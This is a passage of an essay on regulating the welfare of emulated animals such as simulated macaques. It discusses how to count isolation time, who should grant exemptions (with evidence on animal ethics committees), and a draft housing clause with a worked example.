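The European limit on single housing, "the minimum period necessary", needs a clear way of counting time alone. If a researcher runs an emulated macaque alone for an hour, saves her, and resumes the run the next day for another hour, the macaque has been alone for two hours. The count should include all the time she has run alone since she last had company, across every saved state. Otherwise a laboratory could divide a month of isolation into hundreds of short runs and describe each as brief.

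The duty to maintain some contact would most weaken cost as an excuse for isolating an emulated macaque. The macaque can only see, hear and smell a real neighbour if the laboratory runs another emulation, which needs about as much computing as a companion. If recordings did not count as neighbours, isolating the macaque would save almost no money.

### Who would grant the exemptions

In the United States, the laboratory's own animal care committee grants scientific exemptions. In the European Union, a public authority must evaluate each project before it starts, including any justification for departing from the housing rules. A member state may give such tasks to another body only if that body has the necessary expertise and no conflict of interest.

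The record of the American committees weighs against letting laboratories judge themselves. In a 2014 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported that inspectors had cited 531 of 1,117 research facilities for committee failings over three years. Many of the violations were incomplete paperwork, which does not prove that an animal suffered, but others were more serious. At one facility in North Carolina, the committee had approved an experiment on ten rabbits, but the researcher used 46, and 21 died. With emulated animals, someone could exceed the approved number by changing one number in a script.

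*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) examined the committees at 21 of the best-funded research institutions. On average, 67% of the members were animal researchers, as were 93% of the chairs. Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, but the figures come from lists that the institutions had filed with the government. The lists don't show how members vote, but *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes interviews with 28 committee members at four Canadian universities, which found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests.

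Committees also disagree with each other. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked 50 American committees to submit three recent proposals each and had another committee review each proposal. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and the second committee approved most of the proposals that the first had rejected. Whether a laboratory could isolate an emulated macaque might therefore depend largely on which committee it asked.

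That study is 25 years old, but newer evidence is not much more encouraging. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies from several countries. Committee members often described their reviews as more thorough than the documents and transcripts suggested, and written decisions often gave vague reasons. In one survey, committees reported discussing the social housing of primates frequently and in detail, but that was also their own account.

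Chomanski would not conclude that a central authority should take over. He assumes that most people mainly look after their own interests and are neither saints nor sadists. Scientists with complete power over an emulation might therefore neglect it when its welfare conflicts with their work, but the officials who license and inspect them are also mainly self-interested. Officials may also be ignorant or captured by interest groups, and an emulation that depends on a single authority has no alternative if that authority fails it. He cites evidence about other protective institutions, including several studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being.

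He therefore prefers several competing institutions. Humanlike emulations could earn money, pay an agency to protect them, and switch agencies if it did a bad job. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

Chomanski accepts that this probably would not work for animals, because a macaque can't compare agencies or sign a contract. For animals, he relies on the lawsuits by outsiders described earlier, perhaps combined with liability insurance for the laboratories. An insurer would have a financial reason to check how a laboratory treats its emulations. He also worries that governments might narrow the definition of abuse to attract research, and he isn't sure how to prevent this.

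The American committees are good evidence against relying on many separate bodies. Each of the roughly 1,100 facilities in the audit had to appoint its own committee, and this produced inconsistent decisions rather than better protection. If laboratories with emulated animals could choose among several outside bodies, they would have a reason to choose the most lenient.

Chomanski could reply that in-house committees do not compete for anything, and that the central agency did badly too. The same audit found that the department had reduced penalties by an average of 86% from the legal maximum and had closed, without following its own criteria, at least 59 cases involving animal deaths or other serious or repeated violations. This is a fair reply, and it means neither kind of institution deserves much trust on its own.

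One outside body should probably grant exemptions, and many people should check them. With a single body, laboratories could not keep applying to different bodies until one agreed. Several checkers would not create a similar problem, because it does no harm if two of them find the same emulated macaque running alone. Checking should also be much easier than for living monkeys, since an outsider could search a log of runs without visiting a building.

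The body that grants exemptions should not consist mostly of modellers. In Sweden, for example, half of each ethics committee must be laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside the institution. According to *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the lay members.

### A draft clause

A short rule for emulated animals might read as follows.

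1. This clause applies to any emulation detailed enough to reproduce the animal's response to company or its absence.
2. A laboratory that runs an emulated animal for more than one simulated hour must run it with a compatible emulated animal, in an enclosure where each can retreat from the other. If no companion is ready, the laboratory must keep the animal paused.
3. Paragraph 2 does not apply to adults of a species that field evidence shows to live alone. A laboratory must not make such adults share an enclosure, and must give them surroundings that suit their species.
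4. An independent authority may exempt an animal if the study investigates the effects of being alone, or if trials show that the animal and its available partners hurt or frighten each other. Cost, speed and a simpler model are not grounds.
5. Each exemption must state the number of runs and the longest simulated time alone, counted through all saved states from the animal's last contact with a companion. The animal must keep any contact with others that the ground for the exemption allows.
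6. The laboratory must log every run, including failed introductions and deleted copies, and an outside body must hold a copy of the log.

The one-hour allowance is a guess, meant to let programmers test their software.

Suppose a laboratory has emulated a pair of female rhesus macaques and wants to know whether a drug eases the depressive signs that follow the loss of a companion. It plans to remove one partner and run the other alone in an empty room for 28 simulated days, 100 times with the drug and 100 times without. It gives three reasons: it wants to study the loss, using one brain simplifies the model, and it lacks the resources to run neighbours.

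Losing a partner is a valid ground under paragraph 4, but the other two reasons are not. The laboratory can't avoid the clause by calling its emulation too crude to miss a companion, because an emulation that crude would give it nothing to measure.

The study has a valid ground for housing the macaque alone, but not in an empty room. It concerns the loss of one partner, so under paragraph 5 she must still be able to see, hear and smell other monkeys. This is also better science, because a laboratory macaque who loses her partner usually still has other monkeys in the room. The laboratory could put several of its lone macaques in separate enclosures in one simulated room. It would need no extra animals, but its analysis would have to account for the macaques' influence on each other.

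The authority should also question the 200 runs. All of them would use the same macaque, so they would show how much her response varies by chance, but not how other macaques would respond. The authority might approve 20 and ask for evidence that more would help. Four weeks is defensible, because living males housed alone hunched more than paired males over a similar period, but the authority could require the laboratory to stop earlier if the answer is clear. The laboratory should pause the partner it removes, since she would otherwise be alone too. After 28 days, it would have to reunite the pair or stop the run.

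If the laboratory only wanted to know how the drug affects sleep, the macaque would have to stay with her partner. The laboratory could instead run emulated adult Syrian hamsters, each alone, without an exemption, as long as it gave them somewhere to burrow.
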